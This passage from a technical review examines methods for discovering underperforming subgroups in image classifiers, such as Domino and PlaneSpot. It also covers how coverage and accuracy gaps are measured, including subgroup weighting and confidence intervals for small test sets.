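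| Class | Subgroup | Share of high-error cluster | Share of low-error cluster | Share within the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | With a chest drain | 17% | 84% | 80% |
| Carnivores | Bears | 36% | 6% | 20% |
| Outdoor scenes | Forests | 36% | 8% | 20% |
| Household objects | Lamps | 28% | 12% | 20% |
| Abnormal limb | Metal hardware | 29% | 26% | 11% |
| Abnormal limb | Degenerative joint disease | 12% | 8% | 43% |

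The method worked well for collapsed lungs. A reviewer who saw drains in 84% of one cluster and 17% of the other would probably notice the difference. The bears, forests and lamps in CIFAR-100 would be harder to spot, because even the high-error clusters consisted mostly of images of other things.

The search failed on the MURA limb X-rays. The classifier did worst on degenerative joint disease, but this made up only about a tenth of either of the two clusters the search returned. If the percentages all describe the same images, most of the weak subgroup was in other clusters. Clustering can separate a subgroup only if the embedding does, and a network trained to classify many worn joints as normal may not have learned to distinguish them from healthy ones.

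The minimum cluster size also excludes rare subgroups. The hip-fracture audit had 38 subtle fractures, too few to form a cluster of more than 100, so the search could only have returned them as part of a larger group.

### How Domino works

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that later studies often adapt or use for comparison. The method needs labelled images and the classifier's predictions for them, but no access to the classifier's internal workings.

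Domino first computes an embedding of every image with a separate model, such as CLIP for photographs. CLIP embeds images close to text that describes them, and Domino later uses this to name the clusters. If an embedding has more than 256 numbers, Domino compresses it to 128.

It then fits a mixture model, which treats the images as if each came from one of several clusters. Each cluster has a size, a bell-shaped distribution of embeddings, a distribution of true labels and a distribution of predictions. The model scores each image as follows:

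score of an image = sum over clusters j of P(j) × P(embedding | j) × [P(label | j) × P(prediction | j)]^γ

Fitting alternates between estimating which cluster each image belongs to and adjusting the clusters to raise the sum of the logarithms of these scores. The number γ controls how much labels and predictions matter compared with appearance. Suppose the classifier labels a photograph "stove", and this prediction has a probability of 0.9 in one cluster and 0.5 in another. The prediction favours the first cluster by a factor of 1.8 when γ is 1, and by a factor of 1.8¹⁰, or about 360, when γ is 10, the value used in Domino's experiments. Similar photographs can therefore fall into different clusters if the classifier gets one right and the other wrong. Eyuboglu and colleagues also tried appending the classifier's loss to the embedding as one more number, but the rest of the embedding outweighed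 it.

Domino also encourages this separation by starting with clusters that each contain mostly one combination of true and predicted label, such as stoves classified as sinks. It fits 25 clusters and returns those where the predictions differ most from the true labels.

To describe a cluster, Domino takes the cluster's average embedding and subtracts the average embedding of its most common class. For a cluster of charcoal stoves, this should remove what all stoves have in common and leave what is specific to charcoal ones. Domino then searches a list of phrases for the one whose embedding best matches the difference. In the ImageNet experiments, the list consisted of "a photo of" followed by each of the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia, so it had no entry for "clay hearth" or any other subgroup whose name takes two words.

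### Testing Domino on planted subgroups

Nobody knows all the weak subgroups of a real classifier, so Eyuboglu and colleagues created their own. They built data sets from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, and planted a weak subgroup in each in one of three ways:

- To make a subgroup rare, they reduced it to between 1% and 10% of its class.
- To create a spurious feature, they selected images so that some other property was correlated with the label.
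- To create label noise, they gave between 1% and 30% of a subgroup's examples a wrong label.

They then trained a classifier on each data set and kept it only if it was at least 10 points less accurate on the planted subgroup than on other images. This gave 1,235 tests, of which 202 involved a rare subgroup, 706 a spurious feature and 327 wrong labels. The main measure was precision-at-10, the fraction of a discovered cluster's ten most typical images that belong to the planted subgroup.

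Domino found 36% of the planted subgroups, 12 points more than earlier methods. Precision was generally lowest for rare subgroups, whichever embedding the researchers used. They attribute this to the small number of images available to the search. If a subgroup makes up 1% of a class of 1,000 images, Domino has to estimate a cluster's 128 means and 128 variances from ten images. A subgroup that the classifier handles poorly because it was rare in training can therefore go undetected if it is also rare in the test set.

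In some of the misses, Domino may have found real weak subgroups that the researchers did not plant, since a trained classifier can have those too. To avoid this problem, the researchers also simulated classifiers whose errors outside the planted subgroup were random. Precision was often higher in these tests, but rare subgroups were still the hardest to find.

The embedding also mattered. With trained photograph classifiers, precision was nearly 15 points higher with CLIP than with the classifier's own embedding. The difference was much smaller for spurious features, probably because a classifier that relies on a feature has to represent it. On photographs, simply grouping images by true and predicted label worked better for spurious features than Domino's mixture model did.

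An outside model has accuracy gaps too. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that embeddings learned from web images may reflect social biases, and ask whether the search might therefore overlook underrepresented groups. CLIP is less accurate on household objects from poor homes, so it may also be worse at grouping them. A search that relies on CLIP could then fail to find the stoves that the classifier mislabels.

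### Discovered subgroups in chest X-rays

*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) applied a simplified version of Domino to a classifier for enlarged hearts, using 223,228 chest X-rays from CheXpertPlus. This dataset also records patients' age, sex, other diseases and many other details. The researchers formed 15 clusters from one tenth of the images and assigned the test set, another tenth, to those clusters. Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across the clusters, compared with 0.80 to 0.95 across groups defined by the recorded details.

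| Discovered subgroup | What distinguished it | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A5 | Positive predictions | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| A10 | Positive predictions, pacemakers, back-to-front X-rays | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| A6 | Nothing recorded | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| A0 | Men with a high body mass index | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| A14 | Support devices, otherwise unexplained | 0.91 | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
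| All test images | | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.86 |

(Specificity is the fraction of images without the disease that the classifier correctly calls negative.)

The comparison with recorded details favours the discovered subgroups, because the search used the classifier's predictions to form them. The overall figures in the table imply that about 15% of the patients had an enlarged heart, and that the classifier was right on about 58% of the images it called positive and 91% of those it called negative. Dividing the test set by prediction alone would therefore produce almost the same range of accuracy as the 15 clusters. A5 is close to such a group, because the classifier called nearly every image in it positive.

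The paper points out that sensitivity and AUC also varied, and that neither depends on how common the disease is in a cluster. But both depend on how the search selects images. A cluster of mostly negative predictions must have low sensitivity, whoever the patients are. Selecting images with similar scores can also lower the AUC, because it leaves smaller differences to rank them by.

The paper suggests that doctors themselves review patients like those in A0, because the classifier found only 10% of the enlarged hearts in that cluster. Yet in the same test set, sensitivity was 0.48 for all men and 0.47 for all patients with a body mass index above 40, about the same as for everyone. A second search, with an embedding trained on biomedical images, found a cluster of older patients with a sensitivity of 0.17, but sensitivity was 0.45 for all patients over 60. The clusters seem to contain the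 cases that the classifier missed, but their descriptions also fit many patients whom it handled no worse than average.

*Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025), an earlier study by the same team (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues), shows how strongly γ affects the clusters. Increasing γ, which gives predictions more weight, widened the accuracy gap between clusters. At first the clusters stayed just as uniform in their recorded details, but eventually they became more mixed. The researchers chose a value just before that point, which limits the problem without removing it. In a collection of skin lesions, they found a cluster of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions with an accuracy of 5%. A classifier that called all 738 malignant would score 2.3%, so this cluster, too, may be mainly a collection of positive predictions.

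The clusters still contain some information. In one test, the researchers added a hospital tag and bright vertical lines to X-rays, mostly those showing enlarged hearts, so that a classifier would learn to rely on these marks. The search had no labels for either mark, but it separated all four combinations of the two and closely estimated the classifier's accuracy on each. This is good evidence that the search can find conspicuous spurious features, but the test did not include a rare subgroup.

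Seven of the 15 descriptions in the 2026 study include the word "unknown". Cluster A6 was not strongly associated with any recorded detail, and two clusters with similar profiles, A4 and A14, differed by 24 points in sensitivity. The images in an unexplained cluster could share a property that nobody recorded, or have nothing in common that a person would recognise. The paper recommends that a specialist examine the images, and that doctors rely less on the classifier for such clusters even if nobody finds an explanation. But developers don't know which new images to collect if nobody can say what the existing ones have in common.

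Changing the embedding also changed the subgroups. Four clusters were associated with lung diseases with the biomedical embedding, but none were with CLIP. In the 2025 study, clusters of X-rays did not align well with patients' age, sex or ethnicity, so this kind of search cannot replace comparing those groups directly.

### Controlled tests with known blind spots

Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, tested four search methods on classifiers for which they knew every weak subgroup, or blind spot. They generated simple images of coloured shapes and trained networks to say whether an image contained a square. They created one to three blind spots in each network by mislabelling every training image with a certain combination of properties, such as a square together with a striped circle. Accuracy was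 close to zero inside the blind spots and about 99% elsewhere.

The researchers counted a blind spot as found if at least 80% of its images fell in clusters where at least 80% of the images came from that blind spot. They then planted blind spots in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and lowered both thresholds to 50%.

| Method | Blind spots found, shapes | Clusters that matched no blind spot, shapes | Blind spots found, photographs |
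|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

PlaneSpot, the researchers' own method, compresses the classifier's embedding to two numbers, adds the classifier's confidence, and clusters the result. Even with the lower thresholds, it found fewer than half of the blind spots in photographs. All the methods did worse when a classifier had several blind spots, often because they merged two into one cluster. On the shapes, all except Spotlight were worse at finding blind spots defined by more properties, which occur less often. On photographs, all four methods did worse on narrow blind spots such as "elephants with people" than on broad ones such as "zebras".

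The planted failures came from wrong labels, so the study does not directly test subgroups that are weak because they were rare in training. Near-total failure on a subgroup should also be easier to detect than a 20-point gap. However, the photograph classifiers probably also had natural blind spots, and the study could not credit a method for finding them.

The methods rank differently on different benchmarks. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) compared several of them on 886 of Domino's published tests. Its own method did best, usually followed by Domino and Spotlight, with PlaneSpot last. Each of the three papers ranks its own method first. *HiBug2* (2025) notes that the field has no standard way to evaluate such methods and that researchers often build their own data sets. Most papers report precision because, as *GH-ESD* (2025) explains, one method may split a subgroup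 that another merges, so the number of subgroups found depends on the rule for matching them. But precision does not measure how many weak subgroups a search missed.

### Do the results help people?

A cluster is only useful if someone can work out what its images have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed groups of COCO photographs to 15 computer science students. For each group, the students wrote down where they thought an object-detection classifier was weak, such as on "broccoli on pizza". Some groups came from Domino, some from PlaneSpot, and some were random samples of the classifier's errors.

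To check each description, the researchers used CLIP to find photographs that might match it, confirmed up to 40 by hand, and measured the classifier's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 points lower on these photographs than on the object in general. Of the descriptions based on Domino, 73% were correct, compared with 49% of those based on PlaneSpot and 35% of those based on random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant.

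Descriptions that fitted their group well were no more likely to be correct. Those that matched at least 15 of the 20 images shown were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions based on the two search methods. Plumb and colleagues explain how this can happen. Suppose that a classifier recognises 90% of zebras photographed with people. If a search returns only the other 10%, every image in the group shows a zebra with people and the accuracy is zero, so the user wrongly concludes that the classifier fails whenever people are present. The older patients in the X-ray study may be another example.

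People also often described the same group differently. Three students described each group, and their descriptions were all equivalent for only 25% of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, and all different for 30%.

The results are less informative about rare subgroups. Johnson and colleagues excluded 44 of the 180 descriptions because they found fewer than 15 matching photographs for each, which probably removed the rarest subgroups from the comparison. The participants were also students looking at familiar objects. A radiologist might recognise a pattern in X-rays that students would miss, or might be more inclined to see one that is not there.

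### Describing subgroups in words

Newer methods use language models to reduce the guesswork. HiBug2 tags images with properties such as an object's colour and pose, then searches for combinations of tags with many errors, so every subgroup it finds is already described by its tags. The combinations overlap, and fixing one also improved accuracy on others that shared a tag with it, so a long list of weak subgroups may have only a few causes. In GH-ESD, a language model proposes possible weaknesses and a vision-language model searches for images that fit them.

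Other methods start from the classifier and produce descriptions without a labelled collection. *DEXTER* (2025) searches for the words that most strongly activate a class, then uses CLIP to find matching images. *UNBOX* (2026) needs only the classifier's output probabilities. It generates images that the classifier assigns to a class with high confidence, then uses a vision-language model to describe them.

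These two methods were tested on Waterbirds, and DEXTER was also tested on the blond men in CelebA. Those subgroups are rare but also lack a spurious feature, so success on them does not show that a method can find a subgroup whose only disadvantage is its rarity.

*A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (Liu, Bhatia and Fetit, 2026) tested rarity separately by planting three kinds of failure in chest X-ray classifiers: a rare subgroup, a spurious feature and wrong labels. The rare subgroup was side views, which made up only 2% of the training images with enlarged hearts. The spurious feature was a support device, and the wrong labels were on front views. The researchers then ran Domino with different information about each X-ray. The table gives the average precision-at-10.

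| Information used | Rare subgroup | Spurious feature | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray only | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| X-ray and scan details | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Scan details only | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Written report and scan details | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| All errors, without clustering | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.67 |

The method names a cluster by comparing the words in the reports and scan details of misclassified patients with those of correctly classified patients in the same class. When the search used the scan details, the word that stood out most for the rare subgroup was "lateral", the medical term for a side view.

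Clustering helped most with the rare subgroup, which seems to contradict Domino's own benchmark. But the weak subgroup made up 20% of the images in each test set of 300 X-rays, compared with 2% of the training data. At 2%, a test set would have contained at most six such images, and precision-at-10 could not have exceeded 0.6. Liu and colleagues also reported only the best of up to five clusters in each run, and a user who didn't already know the answer could not tell which cluster that was. The scan details also record the view directly, so the subgroup was hardly hidden. The result for the X-ray alone is more realistic, but even that assumes that someone has collected plenty of side views for testing.

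When labels were wrong, several versions did no better than looking at all the errors together. The word that stood out was "portable", which is only indirectly related to the mislabelled front views, because portable scanners take front views. A developer might therefore have blamed the scanner instead of the labels.

A short description can also miss the reason for a failure. *VISLIX* (2025) criticises text explanations for being too general and overlooking subtle errors. *CB-SLICE* (2026) tries to address this by finding combinations of recognised properties that lead to errors. In one example, a network had to add two handwritten digits, and the pair (2, 2) was underrepresented. The network correctly recognised both digits as 2 but gave their sum as 5. "Images with a 2" would describe this failure poorly, and more varied handwriting would probably not fix it, since the network could already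 read the digits.

### Is a weak subgroup rare?

A search for errors can find subgroups that are weak for reasons other than rarity. In the k-means results, bears, forests and lamps were more common in the high-error clusters, even though the CIFAR-100 subgroups are all the same size. The Domino paper reviews 13 weak subgroups from earlier studies, including some in speech and text, and attributes seven to a spurious feature, five to rarity and one to wrong labels. Some of those five attributions to rarity are uncertain. For example, the classifier missed cervical hip fractures more often than an even rarer type of fracture.

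Rarity also does not always produce a weak subgroup. For rare subgroups in photographs, Eyuboglu and colleagues' benchmark includes 197 simulated tests and 177 tests with trained classifiers that had the required 10-point gap. For X-rays, it includes 55 simulated tests and 15 with trained classifiers. If the researchers started from the same data sets for both kinds of test, making a subgroup rare created a gap of that size in about 90% of the photograph tests but only 27% of the X-ray tests.

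Suppose that a search returns a cluster of misclassified stoves and someone describes it as "charcoal stoves". A developer could find out whether scarcity is the likely cause as follows:

1. Collect new photographs of charcoal stoves without looking at the classifier's predictions, and measure accuracy on them. If it is about the same as for other stoves, the search has only gathered some errors that look alike.
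2. Count the charcoal stoves in the training set. The search usually runs on other images, so the size of the cluster does not give this number. If 400 of the 1,000 training stoves burn charcoal, scarcity is an unlikely explanation.
3. Check the labels of those training images, since wrong labels can lower accuracy even when there are many images.
4. Look for a feature that most other stoves have and charcoal stoves lack, such as an extractor hood. Test the classifier on charcoal stoves under a hood and on other stoves without one.
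5. If charcoal stoves are rare and the other explanations fail, add new photographs of them and retrain. For comparison, add the same number of photographs of other stoves instead.

Only the last step changes the number of images. If collecting more is too expensive, the developer can remove photographs of a common kind, such as gas burners, until there are as few of them as of charcoal stoves. If accuracy on gas burners then falls to about the same level as on charcoal stoves, scarcity alone could account for the original gap. If it stays high, charcoal stoves may be harder to recognise, or gas burners may benefit more from their resemblance to the other stoves in the class.

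## How are coverage and the accuracy gap measured?

The simplest measure of coverage is the number of training images a subgroup has, and the simplest measure of an accuracy gap is a difference in recall. Both can mislead, because a count doesn't reflect how varied the images are and recall on a rare subgroup may depend on a few dozen test images. If a classifier is 90% accurate on each of 20 subgroups, and the test set has 50 images of each, the lowest observed accuracy will typically be about 81% by chance. Researchers have proposed other measures of coverage but have seldom checked whether these measures predict where a classifier fails.

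### Counts and attribute frequencies

Counting a subgroup's images requires defining the subgroup and labeling the training set by subgroup. Counting also assigns each image to one subgroup, although an image can help a classifier recognize several.

*Capturing long-tail distributions of object subcategories* (Zhu, Anguelov and Ramanan, 2014) used existing annotations for PASCAL, a standard photograph collection, to group photographs of buses and people by which parts of the bus or person were visible. Most of these patterns were rare, which Feldman cites in support of the theory of memorisation. However, the study does not report accuracy for each pattern, so it does not show that the rare ones caused errors.

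Zhu and colleagues found that subgroups can benefit from shared images. They built object detectors from templates, each representing one kind of appearance. On the eight classes with the most varied appearance, a standard detector with six templates had an average precision (a score that combines precision and recall) of 12%. With 50 templates, this fell to 7% because each template had fewer training images. A better starting point raised it to 13%, and sharing images between templates raised it to 25%. For example, three-quarter views of a bus could be used to train both the front-view and side-view templates. Counting each subgroup's images separately would not capture this benefit.

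A later study measured the rarity of visual attributes automatically. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Attribute Imbalance in Vision Datasets*, describe earlier work by Tang and colleagues (2022) on attributes within a class as purely qualitative. They calculated a scarcity score for each image:

1. Use CLIP to assign the image one value for each of 20 attributes, such as colour, material and shape. The full list has more than 300 values.
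2. Within each class, rank the values of each attribute from most to least common.
3. Add up the image's 20 ranks. A higher total means a rarer image.

On 12 standard data sets, images with common attributes usually had high accuracy, but images with one rare attribute did not consistently have low accuracy. For example, a stove in an unusual colour may still have an ordinary shape. The total score was a better predictor of accuracy than a single rare attribute, since accuracy gradually fell as the score rose.

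Chen and colleagues call this sum of ranks the scarcity of a combination, but it can rank a common combination as scarcer than one that never occurs. If 51% of the stoves in a class are white and electric and 49% are black and gas, a black gas stove has the second most common value for both colour and fuel, so its score is 4. A white gas stove has a score of only 3, although the class contains none.

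The correlation with accuracy could also have causes other than scarcity. Mislabelled images can have high scarcity scores, just as they can have high memorisation scores, and a network's predictions for them would usually be counted as errors. CLIP may assign odd attributes to blurred or cluttered images, which are hard to classify however many similar images the training set contains.

### Variety and place of origin

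The Vendi Score measures variety without naming any attributes. It starts from a table of the similarity between the embeddings of every pair of images, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Dividing the table by the number of images, N, and finding its eigenvalues λ gives

Vendi Score = exp(−(λ₁ log λ₁ + λ₂ log λ₂ + … + λₙ log λₙ))

The result is an effective number of different images, which is 1 if all N images are identical and N if they are all unrelated.

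Basu and colleagues calculated this score for 20 kinds of object and scene in web data, using only countries with more than 100 images of that kind. In Re-LAION, one of the collections, the average score was 16.4 for shops and 4.6 for kitchens. Countries with more images tended to have more varied ones, but the rank correlation averaged only 0.54, and for kitchens it was 0.36. Norway had more images than Mexico but less variety, because its images were mostly of mountains, scenic views and bridges.

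A rare subgroup barely changes the score for a whole class. If a class contains 950 identical photographs of an electric stove and 50 identical photographs of a charcoal stove, and the two kinds have zero similarity, the score is 1.22, compared with 1 for electric stoves alone and 2 for equal numbers of each. Developers should therefore calculate the score separately for each subgroup, using the same number of images each time, because a larger set can reach a higher score. If the CLIP embeddings of very different clay hearths are similar, the score will be too low.

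Basu and colleagues also estimated where images came from by having a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, find place names in their captions, look up each name in a geographical database and choose a country. On 5,000 web captions labelled by hand, 91% of the countries the model named were correct, and it found 93% of the countries in the researchers' labels.

The main weakness of this method is that 55% to 58% of captions in the three English-language collections gave no location. The share was 16% to 25% for flags but 82% to 88% for kitchens, so the method works worst for the household scenes where income and country matter most. The captions that do name a place may also be unrepresentative, since people have more reason to mention a location when it is unusual or attractive.

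Basu and colleagues tested an image generator, not a classifier, so their study doesn't show whether variety or origin predicts accuracy gaps. In Rolf and colleagues' experiments, a subgroup's error fell predictably as its image count rose, but the audits found small subgroups with high accuracy and large ones with low accuracy. Counts are therefore better for predicting how adding images of a subgroup would change its accuracy than for predicting which subgroup has the lowest accuracy. The memorisation score measures more directly whether a network depends on a particular image, but computing it requires training the network many times.

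### Formulas for subgroup performance

Suppose that a test set contains 1,000 stoves, and a classifier recognises 672 of 700 gas stoves, 230 of 250 electric stoves and 30 of 50 charcoal stoves. Within a single class, accuracy on a subgroup is the same as recall. If r is the recall on a subgroup, p is its share of the class and K is the number of subgroups, the common summaries are:

| Measure | Formula | Stoves |
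|---|---|---|
| Class recall | p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + … + pₖrₖ | 0.932 |
| Worst-group accuracy | lowest r | 0.60 |
| Largest gap | highest r − lowest r | 0.36 |
| Unweighted mean | (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₖ) / K | 0.827 |
| Variance between subgroups | sum of (r − unweighted mean)² / (K − 1) | 0.039 |

Worst-group accuracy and the largest gap depend only on the extremes. If recall on electric stoves fell from 0.92 to 0.61, neither would change, but the unweighted mean would fall to 0.723. The unweighted mean also depends on how finely someone divides the class. With electric stoves still at 0.92, splitting the gas stoves into four brands, each with a recall of 0.96, would raise the mean to 0.893 without any change in the classifier.

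Some software reports a ratio instead of a difference. The ratio of the highest recall to the lowest is 1.6 in this example, but the ratio of the highest error rate to the lowest is 10, so a report has to state which ratio it uses.

None of these formulas uses the number of training images, so none shows whether the errors fall mainly on rare subgroups. Weiss, in *The Impact of Small Disjuncts on Classifier Learning*, proposed a measure that does, called error concentration. It applies to programs that learn explicit rules, and it orders the rules by the number of training examples that each classifies correctly. Starting with the smallest rule, we add up the share of all test errors and the share of all correct test classifications, and plot one against the other. If errors are unrelated to size, the result is a diagonal line. Then

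error concentration = 2 × area under the curve − 1

Error concentration is 1 if the smallest rules make all the errors and no correct classifications, 0 if the curve follows the diagonal, and −1 if the largest rules make all the errors and no correct classifications. On the Vote data set, the smallest rules made 5.1% of the correct classifications but 73% of the errors, and the error concentration was 0.848. Across 30 data sets, error concentration for the decision-tree program C4.5 ranged from 0.040 to 0.874, with a mean of 0.471.

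Neural networks have no such rules, but we can make the same calculation with subgroups ordered by their number of training images. If charcoal stoves are the rarest in training and gas stoves the most common, the classifier in the example has an error concentration of 0.37. Charcoal stoves account for 29% of its errors but only 3% of its correct answers.

An accurate classifier can have a high error concentration. Every C4.5 classifier with an error rate below 12% had a value above 0.5, perhaps because the classes it learned well contained large, easy groups that produced almost no errors. A classifier can also perform poorly on a subgroup when the value is near or below zero, since that subgroup may be large, like degenerative joint disease in the MURA X-rays.

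### Weighting subgroups equally

Bellinger and colleagues adapted balanced accuracy to give the subgroups of the smaller class equal influence. They gave each test image a weight w:

weighted recall = sum of w over the correctly classified images / sum of w over all images in the class

utility-weighted balanced accuracy = ½ × (recall on the larger class + weighted recall on the smaller class)

For an image in the smaller class, the weight w is the number of training images in the larger class's biggest subgroup divided by the number in the image's own subgroup. Every image in the larger class has a weight of 1.

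Maxson, Corizzo and colleagues give an example in *Correcting Performance Estimation Bias in Imbalanced Classification with Minority Subconcepts*. One subgroup makes up 90% of the smaller class and has a recall of 0.95, and the other makes up 10% and has a recall of 0.10. The ordinary class recall is

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.865

With equal weight for each subgroup, it is

(0.95 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.525

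If recall on the larger class is 0.95, balanced accuracy is 0.91 without the weights and 0.74 with them. The weighted figure measures average performance when every subgroup counts equally, and does not predict how often the classifier will be right. On new images in the same proportions, the classifier would still recognise 86.5% of the smaller class.

#### When the test images have no subgroup labels

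The original method requires subgroup labels for every test image. Maxson and colleagues need them only for the training images, which they use to train a second classifier that estimates the probability of each subgroup. The weight of a test image is then its expected weight:

w = sum over subgroups of P(subgroup | image) × weight of that subgroup

Suppose common stoves have a weight of 1 and charcoal stoves a weight of 9. An image with a 30% probability of showing a charcoal stove gets a weight of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 9 = 3.4. With probabilities, an ambiguous image doesn't have to be put entirely in one subgroup.

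The researchers tested this on tabular data sets from two public repositories, Keel and PMLB. They merged the original classes into two larger ones, treated the original classes as subgroups, and made the subgroups of the smaller class progressively rarer. The table shows the correlation across data sets between overall balanced accuracy and balanced accuracy on the largest and smallest of those subgroups.

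| Weights | Keel (8 data sets), largest | Keel, smallest | PMLB (48 data sets), largest | PMLB, smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.946 | 0.194 | 0.985 | 0.789 |
| Predicted subgroups | 0.789 | 0.442 | 0.955 | 0.826 |
| True subgroups | 0.708 | 0.590 | 0.936 | 0.889 |

Without weights, the overall score on Keel correlated strongly with performance on the largest subgroup but weakly with performance on the smallest. The correlation for the smallest subgroup was 0.194, but with only eight data sets, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8. The PMLB results are more reliable and show the same pattern, with a much smaller difference. In both collections, the predicted weights produced part of the improvement that the true weights did. Results for AUC were less consistent.

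Recall on the same larger class makes up half of each of these balanced accuracy scores. This shared half tends to raise all the correlations, so the overall score may be an even worse guide to recall on the smallest subgroup than the table suggests.

#### Results on medical images

Maxson and colleagues applied the method to four sets of medical images: the CXR14 chest X-rays, 2,556 chest X-rays from the Ottawa Hospital, a collection covering pneumonia, COVID-19 and tuberculosis, and the HAM10000 skin lesion images. As with the tabular data, they merged diagnoses to create classes with known subgroups. They trained one set of classifiers on embeddings and another set, which used the VGG16 network design, directly on the images.

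The medical results are plots for individual data sets, without the correlations that summarise the tabular results. The researchers report the same general pattern, in which weighting lowers the score when small subgroups are harder to classify and raises it when they are easier. In the Ottawa X-rays, the smaller subgroups were easier for VGG16, and weighting raised its F1 score (a combination of recall and positive predictive value). The subgroups were separate diagnoses, which may look less alike than the subgroups of a natural class, such as collapsed lungs with and without a drain.

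The earlier tabular study also found mixed results. Weighting lowered the score on about half of the 16 data sets. On one data set of printed letters, where performance fell steadily as subgroups got smaller, weighting lowered the AUC from 0.736 to 0.585. On three others, at least one of the smallest subgroups was noticeably easier to classify than the larger ones, and weighting raised the score. The plots suggest that these easy subgroups were well separated from the other class.

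#### Limits of predicted weights

Predicted weights are least reliable when both classifiers fail on the same images. Suppose that the smaller class in the earlier example has 1,000 test images and that the second classifier correctly identifies only the ten images of the rare subgroup that the main classifier gets right. It mistakes the other 90 for the common subgroup and gives them a weight of 1. With a weight of 9 for the ten it identifies, weighted recall is

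(855 + 10 × 9) / (900 + 10 × 9 + 90) = 0.875

This is slightly above the unweighted 0.865, although the classifier misses 90% of the rare subgroup. Real errors would rarely overlap so completely, but a subgroup with few training images is likely to be difficult for both classifiers.

A standard method for predicting people's race and ethnicity has a similar weakness. In *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024), its AUCs were 0.61 and 0.77 for the two smallest groups and above 0.9 for all the others. The paper shows that these prediction errors can substantially bias estimates of the gap between groups.

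Maxson and colleagues found that more accurate subgroup classifiers gave weights closer to the true ones. The correlation between a classifier's balanced accuracy and the error in its weights was strong on Keel (−0.89) but weak on PMLB (−0.39). They recommend reporting the weighted and unweighted scores together and examining individual subgroups when the two disagree. Agreement is less informative because the subgroup classifier may have missed the rare subgroup.

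### Small test sets

All these measures become unreliable when a subgroup has few test images. The standard error of a recall of r on n images is

standard error = √(r × (1 − r) / n)

For a recall of 0.90 measured on 40 images, the standard error is √(0.90 × 0.10 / 40) = 0.047, or nearly 5 points. If the classifier gets 36 of the 40 right, the Wilson 95% confidence interval runs from 77% to 96%. Wilson's method also works when there are no errors, whereas the standard error formula gives zero. For example, under Wilson's method, ten correct answers out of ten are compatible with a true recall as low as 72%.

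These calculations assume that the images are independent. Suppose the 40 photographs come from ten homes, four from each, and the classifier's results within a home have a correlation of 0.5. The photographs then carry about as much information as 16 independent ones, and the standard error is 7.5 points. Dollar Street and many X-ray collections include several images from each home or patient, so an analyst should calculate intervals by home or patient instead of by image.

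#### The lowest of many scores

Choosing the worst subgroup after seeing the results creates a further bias. If a classifier's true accuracy is 90% on each of 20 subgroups of 50 images, the average subgroup has five errors, but the worst is expected to have about nine, for an accuracy of about 81%. The chance that at least one subgroup scores 80% or less is 39%, even though the true gap is zero.

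Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found this problem in every summary of group differences they examined, including the largest gap. In their simulations, they split 5,000 people into 5 to 150 equal groups, and every summary overstated the true differences. The error grew with the number of groups because each group became smaller. A developer who compared the accuracy gap across 40 kinds of stove with the gap across 15 types of kitchen could therefore wrongly conclude that the kind of stove mattered more.

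The variance between groups is the easiest summary to correct, because the expected error has a simple formula:

expected observed variance = true variance + mean of the squared standard errors

Lum and colleagues therefore subtract an estimate of the last term. In the example with 20 equal subgroups, the observed variance is 0.0018 on average, all of it from sampling, so the corrected value is zero on average. In the stove example, the correction only reduces the variance from 0.039 to 0.037, because a difference of 36 points is much too large to be sampling error.

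Confidence intervals need more care. Analysts often use the bootstrap, which draws many new samples, with replacement, from the original test set and recalculates the result for each. The original scores already contain sampling error, and the bootstrap adds more. Lum and colleagues correct for both. They checked how often a 95% interval contained the true variance, using 100 groups of 50 people and 1,000 simulations:

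| | No correction | One correction | Both corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| No true differences between groups | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Large true differences | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |

The next test used a classifier that predicts income from census records. Without correction, the fraction of high earners it identified seemed to differ significantly by race and by age. With both corrections, the intervals for these differences included zero. This doesn't show that the classifier treats the groups equally, because some groups were too small to tell.

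#### Reducing the uncertainty

Testing more subgroups makes a false alarm more likely, and wider intervals can correct for this. Testing 20 subgroups at the usual 5% level gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent. Dividing the level by 20 lowers that chance to about 5%. For a subgroup with 50 images and 90% accuracy, this widens the interval from about 8 points on either side to about 13, so real gaps become easier to miss.

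Testing the worst subgroup again on new images is often a better check. In the example with 20 equal subgroups, the one that scored 81% would average 90% on new images. Retesting is especially important after automatic subgroup discovery, which compares many possible groups. *SubROC* (2025), a search method based on AUC, includes a significance test for this reason, but the test can't replace new images for measuring the size of the gap.

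If collecting more images is impossible, a pooled estimate combines a subgroup's own result with the overall result. A simple version is

pooled estimate = k × recall on the subgroup + (1 − k) × overall recall

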